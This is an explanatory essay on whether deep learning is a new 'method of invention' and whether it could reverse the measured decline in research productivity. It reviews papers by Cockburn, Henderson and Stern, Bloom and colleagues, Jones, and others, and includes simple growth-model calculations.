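# Rebecca Henderson on AI as a method of invention, and the decline in research productivity

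## Henderson's claim that deep learning is a new method of invention

A method of invention is a research tool or technique that gives a new way of making many discoveries, rather than a single new product. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, the economists Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019) proposed that deep learning may be such a method, with uses across an unusually wide range of fields. Deep learning means training many-layered neural networks on large data sets to predict or classify. The proposal dates from a conference in September 2017, before large language models, and the three economists had in mind systems that recognised images or predicted how molecules behave.

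In the same years, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that each researcher produces less economic growth than researchers once did. A tool that changes how people make discoveries could in principle slow or reverse that decline. Later writers drew this connection, but Cockburn, Henderson and Stern neither drew it nor cited Bloom and his co-authors.

Rebecca Henderson, an economist of innovation at Harvard University, has long studied how firms organise research. In *Scale, Scope, and Spillovers* (1996), she and Iain Cockburn found that larger research efforts in pharmaceutical firms were more productive, partly because running diverse projects let a firm apply knowledge from one project to another and use knowledge from outside the firm.

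### Hybrid corn and lenses

The phrase "method of invention" comes from Zvi Griliches's work on hybrid corn. Breeders make a hybrid by inbreeding separate lines of corn and then crossing them, which produces offspring that grow more vigorously than either parent. Good hybrids yielded about 15 to 20 percent more than the older varieties. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) set out to explain why some parts of the United States adopted the new seed much earlier and faster than others. Parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn acreage with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that level only after 1948. Part of the explanation was that no single hybrid suited every region. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) called hybridisation "an invention of a new method of innovating", which breeders had to apply afresh in each locality because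 a strain that suits one growing season may fail in another.

Evenson and Kislev (2005) note that hybridisation alone did not give farmers usable varieties. Seed companies and public experiment stations had to develop them, and the companies started where they expected the largest profits. A method of invention increases what further research can yield, but how soon anyone benefits depends on who does that research and where.

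Cockburn and colleagues add the older example of optical lenses. Lenses were directly valuable in spectacles, but they were also used in microscopes and telescopes, which opened whole fields of inquiry by making very small and very distant objects visible for the first time. In the researchers' account, the effect on science far outweighed the effect on eyesight.

Cockburn and colleagues compare this idea with a better-known one, the general purpose technology. Economists usually reserve that term for a technology that many sectors use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further innovation in those sectors. The electric motor, a standard example, changed manufacturing, farming, retail and house-building. A technology can meet this description without changing how anyone does research, and a research tool can transform one science but be useless elsewhere. They therefore use a table to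 classify technologies by both properties.

| | Not a general purpose technology | General purpose technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Not a method of invention** | Industrial robots | Robots that sense and react, such as autonomous vehicles |
| **Method of invention** | Fixed algorithmic tools, such as those behind fMRI brain scans | Deep learning |

An industrial robot performs a programmed task in a controlled setting, often inside a cage on a car assembly line, and contributes little to research. Autonomous vehicles might spread through much of the economy, but they would mainly change transport and other services. The algorithms that turn scanner signals into images of brain activity gave neuroscience a new way of working, but have no obvious use in other fields. Genetically engineered laboratory mice profoundly changed biomedical research but have no relevance to aerospace. Of the technologies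 in the table, only deep learning has both properties. Cockburn and colleagues count only a handful of earlier technologies that had both, and say that economists poorly understand the dynamics of such technologies.

### From better prediction to faster growth

Henderson's argument starts from the claim that a problem of classification or prediction limits many research projects. For example, a chemist may want to know which compounds will act on a target, or a geneticist may want to know which stretches of a genome matter. If such questions are slow or expensive to answer, they delay all the work that depends on them.

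Henderson next argues that deep learning is unusually good at answering these questions. A neural network uses numerical weights to turn inputs into outputs, measures how far its outputs are from reality, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. For decades, adding more data and layers brought disappointing gains. In the early 2000s, new training techniques produced networks whose predictions kept improving as the data grew, and in 2012 one of them did surprisingly well in the ImageNet competition for recognising pictures. Programs with fixed instructions, including classical statistical methods, do badly on many problems of this kind.

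The procedure is not limited to pictures. Given enough data, researchers in medicine, materials science or economics can use much the same algorithms. Cockburn and colleagues infer that this makes existing research cheaper and better. They also infer that it expands the "playbook", their term for letting researchers take on problems they previously had to leave alone. Together these effects would reshape the ideas production function, the equation economists use to relate research inputs and existing knowledge to new ideas. Cockburn and colleagues suggest the resulting growth could "eclipse any near-term impact of AI on jobs, organizations, and productivity".

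In 2017 the claim about neural networks was already well supported, but the claim about research had much less support. Cockburn and colleagues illustrate the second claim with examples, chiefly from drug discovery. They do not estimate how much research is limited by prediction rather than by experiments, funding or a lack of good questions, though the size of the whole effect depends on that share. They call this part of their discussion "largely speculative". They also make clear that if deep learning is only a general purpose technology, it will bring new products in many sectors but leave the innovation process unchanged.

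Even a tool with both properties might disappoint because of the incentives firms face. Whoever improves a research tool captures only a small part of the value of what others later discover with it, so private firms tend to invest too little in such tools. General purpose technologies have a related problem, because an advance in one sector improves the core technology for all the others, but the firm that paid for the advance cannot charge them. The basic algorithms of deep learning are public, but a company can keep its data to itself. Cockburn and colleagues expect firms to race for an early lead in data, duplicating one another's efforts, and then to shut rivals out. Each firm would then train on only a fragment of the field's data, so they are interested in rules that encourage data sharing.

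In *Comment on "The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation"* (2019), Matthew Mitchell, an economist at the University of Toronto, questions whether "invention" is the right word. He calls machine learning "a sophisticated sort of mimicking", in which the system finds what has worked by some criterion and exploits it. It might therefore be a general purpose technology for imitation. His example is the news aggregator, which uses machine learning to match readers with stories that other people wrote. The service is new and valuable, and some publishers regard it as infringement.

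Mitchell is interested in patents and copyright. A tool that makes innovation cheaper usually weakens the case for strong protection, since inventors have smaller costs to recover, while a tool that makes copying cheaper strengthens it. The distinction between innovation and imitation also matters for growth. Imitation can help a lagging firm catch up with the best without adding any new ideas, and if copying becomes easy enough, it may discourage people who would have added some. How a network learns does not determine whether it leads to innovation or imitation. A network that has learned only from known compounds can still pick out one that nobody has tried, and if the compound works, that is a discovery by any ordinary standard. Mitchell concludes that the aggregator is both innovation and imitation.

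### The evidence from papers and patents

Cockburn and colleagues tested the thesis by counting publications. They searched a large bibliographic database by keyword and sorted 95,840 AI papers from 1990 to 2015 into learning systems (61.4 percent), robotics (21.6 percent), symbolic systems (12.5 percent) and a small general remainder. Symbolic systems are programs that reason by manipulating symbols according to explicit rules. They also ran a parallel search of US patents up to 2014 and found 13,615. They treated any paper outside computer science as an application of AI.

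A shift appears after 2009. Over seven years the number of applied learning papers more than doubled, until they made up just under half of all AI publications. Applied robotics papers increased as well, though less steeply and for a shorter time, while the total number of AI papers in computer science journals stagnated. By the end of 2015 nearly two-thirds of AI publications lay outside computer science. The growth in learning papers differed greatly between fields:

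| Field | Learning papers, 2004–2006 | Learning papers, 2013–2015 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurology | 271 | 970 | 258% |
| Biology | 258 | 600 | 133% |
| Medicine | 231 | 516 | 123% |
| Materials science | 209 | 429 | 105% |
| Radiology | 94 | 186 | 98% |
| Chemistry | 325 | 490 | 51% |
| Economics | 292 | 423 | 45% |
| Computer science | 3,889 | 4,582 | 18% |
| Physics | 343 | 388 | 13% |
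| Mathematics | 417 | 414 | −1% |

The categories behind these numbers are rough. The keywords for learning include "decision-making", which covers much more than neural networks, and "logic theorist", the name of a 1950s program that proved theorems by symbolic rules. "Computer vision" counts as robotics, although deep learning's most famous early success was in image recognition. Neurology has the highest growth but is probably the least reliable row, because "neural network" is also a term for circuits in the brain. The patents show no comparable shift. Robotics kept its lead to the end of the period, though learning patents accelerated somewhat in the last few years.

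Even with cleaner categories, counting papers would not show whether learning makes researchers more productive. If every biologist replaced an older statistical method with a neural network and discovered exactly as much as before, the count of learning papers in biology would still rise. Showing a gain in productivity requires measuring both what researchers discover and how many researchers it took, and Cockburn and colleagues had neither measure. They claim support only for the idea that learning has the marks of a general purpose technology, and their data don't show whether it is also a method of invention.

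Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2022), three economists at the University of Strasbourg, later came closer to that question in *Artificial intelligence in science*. They are among the writers who discuss the thesis about deep learning together with the finding that research productivity is falling. They collected 260,459 documents on neural networks from 1990 to 2018, using search terms they derived from technical abstracts. The technique had spread to many fields but was still a small part of each. In 2018 neural-network papers made up 2.6 percent of papers in technology, about 1 percent in the physical sciences and 0.3 percent in the life sciences and biomedicine, though the share in the life sciences and biomedicine had grown by 47 percent in a year. Neural-network papers in the life sciences also appeared less and less often in journals that were also classified as computer science,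 a sign that biologists and doctors had adopted the method as their own.

Bianchini and colleagues then compared health science papers that used neural networks with papers that did not, controlling for factors such as the number of authors, the length of the reference list and the standing of the journal. They measured novelty by looking for pairs of journals that no earlier paper in their sample had cited together and that later papers cited together again. Within the health sciences, papers that used neural networks scored 18.6 percent lower on this measure. Across all sciences there was no significant difference. The health science papers that used neural networks received about 10 percent more citations on average, and their citation counts varied more. The pattern held when the researchers left out neuroscience, where the vocabulary is ambiguous, and when they matched each neural-network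 paper with a similar one from the same journal and year.

Bianchini and colleagues interpret this as a sign that health researchers were using deep learning more to cope with the amount of knowledge in their own specialities than to connect distant ones. This fits poorly with the idea that deep learning, like the microscope, opens new domains. But unusual pairs of journals are an indirect sign of originality. A paper presenting a better way to read medical scans could be a large advance and cite only radiology journals. The comparison also covers the years up to 2018, when most users were new to the method. Bianchini and colleagues chose the name "emerging general method of invention" partly because neural networks still accounted for so little of science and partly because they doubted that AI was a general purpose technology in the strict sense.

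### Henderson and the productivity slowdown

The 2019 chapter takes no position on whether research productivity is falling, and it does not say that deep learning would stop a decline. It refers once, in passing, to the economist Benjamin Jones, who is known for the thesis that as knowledge accumulates, researchers must learn more before they can contribute. Cockburn and colleagues cite him where they say it would be helpful to know how far deep learning will lead researchers to change their approach "in order to enhance research productivity".

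Elsewhere in the same volume, Henderson wrote about a different slowdown, in labour productivity. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, asked why output per hour of work was growing so slowly while AI was advancing so fast. In the United States it had grown by 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, but by only 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2016. They considered that hopes for AI might be false, that the statistics might miss its benefits, and that a few firms might be capturing the gains and wasting resources competing for them. They preferred a fourth explanation, that firms need years to build up a new technology and reorganise around it. For example, at least half of American factories still had no electric power in 1919, some thirty years after the key shift in electrical technology began. A decade of slow growth also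 did not have to lead to another, since labour productivity growth in one decade explained less than 1 percent of the variation in the next.

Henderson discussed Brynjolfsson and colleagues' paper in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox"* (2019). She was delighted to see economists attribute a central macroeconomic outcome to organisational inertia, an idea she had once struggled to get published. She had herself studied how a new way of doing pharmaceutical research spread between firms, with Cockburn and Stern in *The Diffusion of Science-Driven Drug Discovery* (1999). She was more careful about whether inertia explained the productivity slowdown. Her "guess" was that the need to change organisations would hold back AI, and she thought Brynjolfsson and colleagues might be underestimating the consequences.

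Society would have to adjust as well as firms. Henderson described meeting the strategy chief of a very large accounting firm that planned to hire 75 percent fewer graduates within four to five years, because AI could take over much of the auditing. If changes like that spread faster than retraining and relocation assistance, she feared a public backlash that could sharply slow the adoption of AI. This made her "a little more pessimistic" than Brynjolfsson and colleagues about how fast AI would be adopted, even before she counted the underinvestment and wasteful racing that she and her co-authors had described. A recovery also faces another obstacle. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) point out that generative AI will raise productivity growth only if it contributes more than the economy loses as the effects of earlier information technology fade.

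Bloom and his co-authors define research productivity as the growth that research produces divided by the effective number of researchers. It can fall even when economic growth is steady. If a country has 2 percent growth with one million researchers and later needs two million for the same 2 percent, its research productivity has halved. Conversely, output per hour can stagnate because firms are slow to use good ideas, even when laboratories produce as many as before. Henderson's comment concerns this second possibility, and the measures she suggests, such as investment in education, are meant to help the economy absorb AI.

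The two slowdowns are hard to separate in the data. Economists cannot count ideas directly, so for the economy as a whole they usually use the growth of total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. That growth also slows when firms leave good ideas unused, which makes researchers look less productive than they are.

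## Is research productivity falling?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the main evidence that research productivity is falling. It defines research productivity as economic growth divided by the effective number of researchers. Many growth models make the testable assumption that research productivity is constant. In those models, a fixed number of researchers keeps the economy growing by the same percentage every year, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate.

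Bloom and colleagues used total factor productivity to measure growth in the United States as a whole. They counted researchers by dividing national investment in research and other intellectual property, such as software, by the average wage of men with a college degree. A laboratory that spends ten times that wage counts as ten researchers, even if some of the money pays for equipment. Without this step, research effort would appear to rise whenever wages did.

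By this count, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. If research productivity had stayed constant, an economy that once grew by 2 percent a year would now be growing by 46 percent. Growth slowed somewhat instead, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or by more than 5 percent a year.

Economists can still reconcile the national figures with constant research productivity. An economy makes more kinds of products as it grows, so the extra researchers may be spread over more projects, with no more of them working on each. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at single products, where this explanation doesn't apply. The best-known example is the computer chip. For more than four decades engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but doing so now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An early draft of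 their paper put the number at more than 75, which indicates how sensitive these counts are to the way economists assign research spending to a product.

The table uses a cautious version of the calculation, in which Bloom and colleagues assumed that the price of a researcher rose 1 percent a year faster than graduate wages. This assumption lowers the estimated growth in the number of researchers. In their main estimates, research productivity falls about one percentage point a year faster.

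| Case | Years | Change in research productivity per year |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.1% |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −5.8% |
| US agriculture | 1970–2007 | −2.7% |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −8.9% |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −5.2% |
| Wheat, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −2.3% |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | +2.3% |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −2.5% |
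| Listed firms, by sales | three decades | −10.1% |
| Listed firms, by sales per worker | three decades | −3.4% |

The paper's abstract says that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look", which is slightly too strong given the cotton figure. The decline in medicine is also less uniform than the drug figure suggests. Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved from cancer with the amount of published research on it, and found that research productivity rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it fell. So in some fields, discoveries may get easier for a while before they get harder. The pattern also appears outside the United States. The research blog Nintil points to a 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund, who applied the same method to firms in China and Germany.

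### Corn after the hybrids

Corn, the crop that led Griliches to write about methods of invention, has had one of the steepest declines in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues measured output by growth in yield per acre. Their narrow measure of research covers work on the seed itself, including cross-breeding and genetic modification, and their broad measure adds work on herbicides and pesticides. Even by their cautious estimate, research productivity fell between 1969 and 2009 by a factor of more than thirty on the narrow measure and about eight on the broad one.

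American farmers had switched to hybrid corn long before the series starts in 1969. Any jump in breeders' productivity when hybridisation arrived would therefore be missing from the data, so the decline is not evidence that the method failed. Breeders kept using it, and average corn yields roughly doubled over the forty years. Nobody knows how many researchers that doubling would have taken without hybrids.

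The figures are more useful for showing what happens once a method of invention is in general use. Research productivity still fell in the decades after hybridisation. A second powerful tool, genetic modification, produced its first commercial corn in the mid-1990s, well inside the period, yet productivity fell steeply on average over the whole period. Even two successful tools may therefore not be enough to hold research productivity steady for decades.

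The agricultural economists Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, doubt that less productive researchers explain slower productivity growth in farming. They treat research as adding to a stock of knowledge that pays off over many years but also loses value. For example, a variety bred to resist a pest becomes less useful when the pest adapts, and breeders then have to do new work just to maintain yields. Dividing yield growth by the number of researchers leaves out the losses they prevented. This is a good reason not to read the corn figures as a measure of breeders' ingenuity. But if maintaining yields takes a growing share of research, each further gain in yield still takes more researchers, which is what Bloom and colleagues set out to measure.

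### The burden of knowledge

The decline could have several causes, and the ratio of growth to researchers does not distinguish between them. People may find the easy ideas first. Another possible cause, which Benjamin Jones examines in *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man* (2009), is that researchers have to learn a growing amount before they can do research. They can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or by specialising more narrowly, which means they need more colleagues to complete a project. Either response lowers output per researcher, even if as many good ideas remain as ever.

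Jones tested this on American patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century. The age at which inventors obtained their first patent rose by a little over half a year per decade, and the average number of inventors on a patent grew by about a sixth per decade. Inventors also became less likely to move between fields. Teams were larger in fields with more prior knowledge to learn, as the thesis predicts, but inventors in those fields did not start noticeably later.

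These trends fit the thesis, but they do not show how much of the fall in research productivity it explains. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) points out that Jones connects the trends to economic growth through a model and does not trace their effect on output in the data. Larger teams may also have other causes, such as cheaper communication.

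### Harder by what standard?

Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Their measure counts percentage gains. Raising corn yields by 2 percent means adding 1.6 bushels an acre when the yield is 80 bushels, and 3.2 when it is 160. Breeders who added the same number of bushels every year would therefore appear to be getting less productive. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* accordingly asked why percentage growth should be the benchmark.

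The objection matters more for some products than for others. Corn yields only doubled, so switching from percentages to bushels would account for only a halving of research productivity, and the actual decline was eightfold or more. But each chip researcher now adds vastly more transistors than in 1971, because the number of transistors on a chip rose more than a millionfold while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. The argument for using percentages is that economists measure living standards that way. If an economy's researchers add the same absolute amount each year, its growth rate will fall towards zero.

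### Are researchers less able?

A different challenge concerns who the researchers are. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that researchers grew from 0.6 percent of the American labour force in 1960 to 1.4 percent in 2017. If the people best suited to research were mostly doing it already, the newcomers would on average be worse at it, and output per researcher would fall even if ideas were no harder to find.

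Ekerdt and Wu inferred ability from earnings. Researchers who left for other work had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of the profession are less able than the average researcher. They attribute most of the fall in researchers' average ability to the expansion of college education, which widened the pool of potential researchers. In the version forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*, they estimate that average ability fell by 37 to 53 percent between 1960 and 2021, depending on the specification, and say that correcting for this shrinks the decline in research productivity "by the same proportion". The central estimate in the 2024 draft is 49 percent. On that estimate, the number of researchers grew about sixfold but their average ability roughly halved, so effective research input grew only about threefold. The growth rate was roughly flat,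 so research productivity fell to about a third of its 1960 level, rather than the sixth implied by a simple headcount.

Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the average wage, which Ekerdt and Wu explain does not correct for changes in researchers' ability. Because less able people earn less, a fall in average ability lowers the average wage, and dividing by a lower wage gives a higher count of researchers. The calculation therefore measures how many researchers there are, not their combined ability. To correct for ability, one would have to divide by the price of a fixed amount of research ability, which rises faster than the average wage.

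The cautious figures in the table give a partial answer. A 49 percent fall over 57 years is about 1.2 percent a year, only slightly more than the 1 percent that Bloom and colleagues allowed for. With that allowance, research productivity still falls by 4.1 percent a year across the whole economy and by 5.8 percent a year in chips.

Some evidence on ability doesn't depend on wages. Ekerdt and Wu compared two American surveys that followed people who were young around 1979 and around 1997. The test scores of those who became scientists and engineers were lower in the later survey, while other people's were not. Ekerdt and Wu also found that, over the first ten years of their careers, inventors who obtained their first patent in the 2010s received roughly 40 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after allowing for the year of the patent. As Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge, the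 burden of knowledge could explain part of that gap, because inventors who have more to learn may take longer to reach their best work.

### Or is growth held back by something else?

Fort and colleagues question whether slow growth means that ideas are scarce. They matched American patents to census records covering almost all private employers from 1977 to 2021, then examined separately whether research spending still produces patents and whether patents are still associated with growth.

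The first link had not weakened. Patents per dollar of research, adjusted for inflation, rose between 1977 and 2017. Earlier economists had found a fall, and so did Fort and colleagues when they looked only at companies listed on the stock market, which account for a shrinking share of patents. But even among listed companies, citations and breakthrough patents per dollar rose. (Breakthrough patents are those whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones.) Firms that increased their research spending by 10 percent obtained about 2.6 percent more patents at the start of the period and 4.8 percent more towards the end.

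If anything, the second link, between patents and growth, grew stronger. In the late 1970s, a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years also had 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker. By 2012–2017 the difference was 3.7 points. But the growth that firms had in common, after allowing for their patents, size and age, declined from the 1990s on. Fort and colleagues suspect that firms now learn less from one another's ideas, perhaps because large companies have become better at keeping rivals from using theirs. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, similarly suggests that ideas may just have become harder to sell.

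Part of the disagreement is about units. Fort and colleagues measure patents per dollar, while Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth per researcher. If each researcher produces one patent a year, an economy with 1,000 patents needs 100 researchers to expand its stock by a tenth, and an economy with 10,000 patents needs 1,000. Patents per dollar stay level, while percentage growth per researcher falls tenfold. Fort and colleagues accept that more patents from more research need not mean a faster rate of growth, but they reply that the nation's total stock of patents has been growing faster, with large ups and downs, which is hard to reconcile with ideas running out.

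Fort and colleagues have a strong case that American firms still get plenty of patents for their research spending, but it is less clear that those patents add as much to the economy as earlier ones did. When a firm's new product mainly replaces a competitor's, the firm may grow quickly while the economy gains little. Using census data on American manufacturers, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, found that the returns to research had risen sharply since 1976, but also that rivals were making firms' innovations obsolete faster. Many ideas are also never patented, and Fort and colleagues acknowledge that these could matter more for growth and be getting scarcer.

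### What is left for a better research tool

If Bloom and colleagues are right, each researcher now produces smaller gains, so a tool that lets researchers search faster or further would directly address the problem. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, the think tank where Goldschlag works, notes that in this case adding more researchers, including artificial ones, would be enough to bring back rapid growth. The example of corn suggests that the tool would have to keep improving, or that other tools would have to follow it.

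A network that predicts which molecule will bind to a target saves a chemist some experiments, but the chemist still needs years of training to know which target matters. A tool that shortened the training, or did the work of a specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit, would do more to ease the burden of knowledge.

On Ekerdt and Wu's account, less of the decline needs fixing, because the part they attribute to researchers' falling average ability should stop by itself once researchers' share of the workforce stops growing. Until then, a tool that helped weaker researchers most could offset some of that part.

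A better research tool would help least if Fort and colleagues are right, because laboratories would produce even more ideas but the obstacles that keep those ideas from spreading to other firms would remain.

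## What a new method of invention could do to the decline

If ideas are getting harder to find, a better research tool could raise growth for good or only for a few decades, depending mostly on whether the tool keeps improving. A short equation shows why:

g = αSA^(−β)

Here g is the growth rate of total factor productivity and S is the number of researchers. A is the stock of ideas, which economists measure by the level of total factor productivity. α (alpha) is the power of research methods, so a better tool raises it. β (beta) sets how fast ideas get harder to find. When the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent, each researcher produces about β percent less growth. Research productivity, g/S, is therefore αA^(−β).

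If β is zero, research productivity doesn't depend on how much people have already discovered, an assumption that Bloom and colleagues tested and rejected. A single improvement in research methods would then raise the growth rate permanently, which economists call a growth effect. If β is above zero, faster discovery uses up the easier ideas sooner, so a single improvement makes the economy permanently richer but speeds up growth only for a time. Economists call this a level effect.

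In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti take values from Bloom and colleagues that imply a β of 3, meaning that 1 percent more ideas make research 3 percent harder. (Charles Jones is also one of Bloom's co-authors.) If the number of researchers grows by 3 percent a year, ideas can grow at a steady 1 percent a year, because the extra researchers exactly offset the rising difficulty. Bloom and colleagues measured somewhat faster growth in American research effort since the 1930s, at 4.3 percent a year.

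If a new tool doubles α overnight, growth jumps to 2 percent, but research then gets 6 percent harder each year while the number of researchers still rises by only 3 percent. Growth therefore fades to 1.5 percent after about 13.5 years and eventually returns to 1 percent. Output ends up about 26 percent higher than it would have been without the tool, because A³ must end up twice as high to cancel out the doubling of α, and the cube root of 2 is 1.26. If α instead keeps rising by 3 percent a year after the doubling, growth stays at 2 percent.

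AI could also do researchers' work itself. S would then include machines and could grow as fast as people build them, even if the human population stayed constant. Fourth, AI could lower β by opening new fields in which each discovery adds less to the difficulty of the next. This is the strongest reading of Henderson's "playbook" claim.

| Change | Growth at first | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
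| None | 1% | 1% |
| α doubles once | 2% | 1% |
| α doubles, then rises 3% a year | 2% | 2% |
| α rises 3% a year without doubling | 1% | 2% |
| Machines make S grow 6% a year | 1% | 2% |
| β falls from 3 to 2 | 1% | 1.5% |

History gives little reason to expect a lower β. Bloom and colleagues considered whether research might get harder within each field while new fields, from steam power and electricity to semiconductors and gene editing, kept the economy growing. But the national figures already include the gains from new fields, and research productivity fell anyway. To lower β, AI would have to open fields faster than past technologies did, or open richer ones. If it opened a single batch of fields and ideas there became harder to find at the usual rate, the effect would be closer to a one-off rise in α.

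Even a successful tool might not end the decline that Bloom and colleagues measured. In every row of the table, long-run growth is steady while the number of human researchers rises by 3 percent a year. Growth per human researcher therefore falls by 3 percent a year, even where AI doubled the growth rate. The decline would stop if the number of researchers stopped rising and α kept rising by 3 percent a year, but growth would then be only 1 percent.

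### Does a method of invention raise growth for good?

Economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve Board make the stronger claim that methods of invention produce "a sustained increase in productivity growth" by lowering the cost of research (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*). They contrast this with ordinary innovations, which raise growth only while their adoption spreads.

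In the worked example, halving the cost of research has the same effect as doubling α, because the same budget buys twice as much research. Half of the extra growth is gone after 13.5 years, and after fifty years growth is back to about 1.1 percent. The claim holds if "sustained" means a decade or two, but if it means permanently, the claim holds only when β is zero or the method keeps improving.

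Baily and colleagues offer evidence of continual improvement, though they present it as a sign that generative AI is a general purpose technology. The cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024, and the price of a given amount of computing on graphics chips fell by about 24 percent a year between 2007 and 2024. If these gains carried over into research, α could keep rising. The case for permanently faster growth therefore depends on deep learning being both a general purpose technology and a method of invention, as Cockburn and colleagues described it.

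But research productivity need not rise as fast as computing costs fall. Baily and colleagues also say it is unsettled whether generative AI can learn the underlying structure of what it describes or relies on a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules of thumb. Without a model of that structure, they argue, a system cannot state fundamental laws. It might still speed up work in existing fields, but it would be less likely to open new ones.

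### Bottlenecks

How much α rises depends on what AI can do in a laboratory and what it leaves to people. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) treats research as a set of tasks. The effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it performs, how well it performs them, and how far the tasks depend on one another. Jones illustrated this dependence in a talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, *AI in Research & Development* (2026), by asking whether understanding a protein is enough to make progress against a cancer. The more researchers need beyond that understanding, the more bottlenecks limit their progress.

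The number θ (theta) represents the strength of the bottlenecks. When θ is 1, overall progress is an ordinary average of the work done on each task. When θ is −1, it is a harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the weakest tasks. If two equally important tasks both start at a level of 1 and one becomes a million times more productive, the ordinary average rises to about 500,000, but the harmonic mean rises only to about 2.

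Jones estimates that about a third of research spending goes on non-labour inputs, including equipment, buildings and materials, and he treats this as the machine share. Suppose θ is −1 and machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do. The third of the budget that paid for those tasks can now pay for human work, so researchers can do 1.5 times as much of it. The machine tasks also stop limiting the rest, which raises the rate of progress by another factor of 1.5, for a total of 2.25.

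The same reasoning gives the limit when AI also takes over human tasks. If AI automates a quarter of them, the tasks left to people used to take half the budget. Each of the two gains is then a factor of 2, so the limit is 2 × 2, or 4. If AI automates 90 percent, the remaining human tasks used to take a fifteenth of the budget, and the limit is 15 × 15, or 225.

Jones's multiples describe the initial jump in progress. The last column of the table shows the result of treating each one as a single rise in α, with β equal to 3 as in the worked example.

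| What infinitely good AI does | Limit on initial progress | Long-run gain in output |
|---|---|---|
| Half of today's machine tasks | 1.44 times | 13% |
| All of today's machine tasks | 2.25 times | 31% |
| Those, plus 25% of human tasks | 4 times | 59% |
| Those, plus 90% of human tasks | 225 times | about sixfold output |

The top row may be the most realistic for AI that doesn't take over any human tasks, because a language model doesn't replace a telescope, a centrifuge or the building that houses them. The larger limits assume that all this equipment also becomes infinitely productive.

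Widening the range of tasks that AI can do therefore matters more than perfecting it at a few. If people keep about half of their present tasks, even infinitely good machines fall just short of making progress ten times faster. To reach that goal, machines need to become about a hundred times more productive if AI does 60 percent of the tasks people do now, and about ten times more productive if it does 80 percent. Jones expects much larger gains in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, than in drug development or particle physics, where experiments take up much of the work.

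All these numbers depend on θ. Jones takes the value of −1 from an earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ for each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It was below zero in every field, and about −1 in the median one. That study looked at how the output of teams varied with the people in them, so it is only indirect evidence about machines. Jones also points out that a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take a person a lifetime, yet economists' understanding of the economy has advanced far more slowly. This is good evidence that speeding up one task is not enough, but weaker evidence about a technology that might take over many tasks at once.

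### Explosion or slow acceleration?

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), a chapter by Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in the same volume as Henderson's, shows how research could escape these limits. When tasks depend heavily on one another and ideas get harder to find, automating some research tasks once produces only a level effect. But if AI automates a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, growth is permanently higher even with a fixed number of researchers, because they concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. This has the same effect in the equation as a steady rise in α.

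If machines take over all research tasks, growth can explode. A growing economy can build more machine researchers, whose ideas make the economy grow faster, so it can build still more. In the equations, output becomes infinite within a finite time.

This result also depends on β. In Aghion and colleagues' example, people still make all the goods, and growth explodes only if β is below 1. With a β of 3 it doesn't, because the economy cannot add machine researchers fast enough to keep up with the rising difficulty of research. Automating goods production as well makes an explosion much easier, because machines can then produce more machines without human labor.

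A milder acceleration might not require full automation. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Tamay Besiroglu, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Neil Thompson on deep learning and capital. In this view, growth could speed up simply because AI lets scientists use more computing power, since society can keep adding computers in a way it cannot keep adding people. Aghion and colleagues' model supports this if machines can replace researchers easily enough. But if θ is below zero, as Jones's evidence suggests, the shortage of people eventually limits growth again.

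AI research may be the field where the bottlenecks are weakest, since so much of it takes place on computers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares them with skilled people on software and AI research tasks. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimated that the best model at the time had a 50% chance of completing largely software tasks that take skilled people about an hour. That length had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, and later models can complete much longer tasks. If AI improves AI, it can keep getting better without an ever-larger human workforce, which is the condition for a lasting rise in growth. But METR's results measure how well models perform tasks, not how much faster AI research as a whole advances, let alone research that depends on laboratories.

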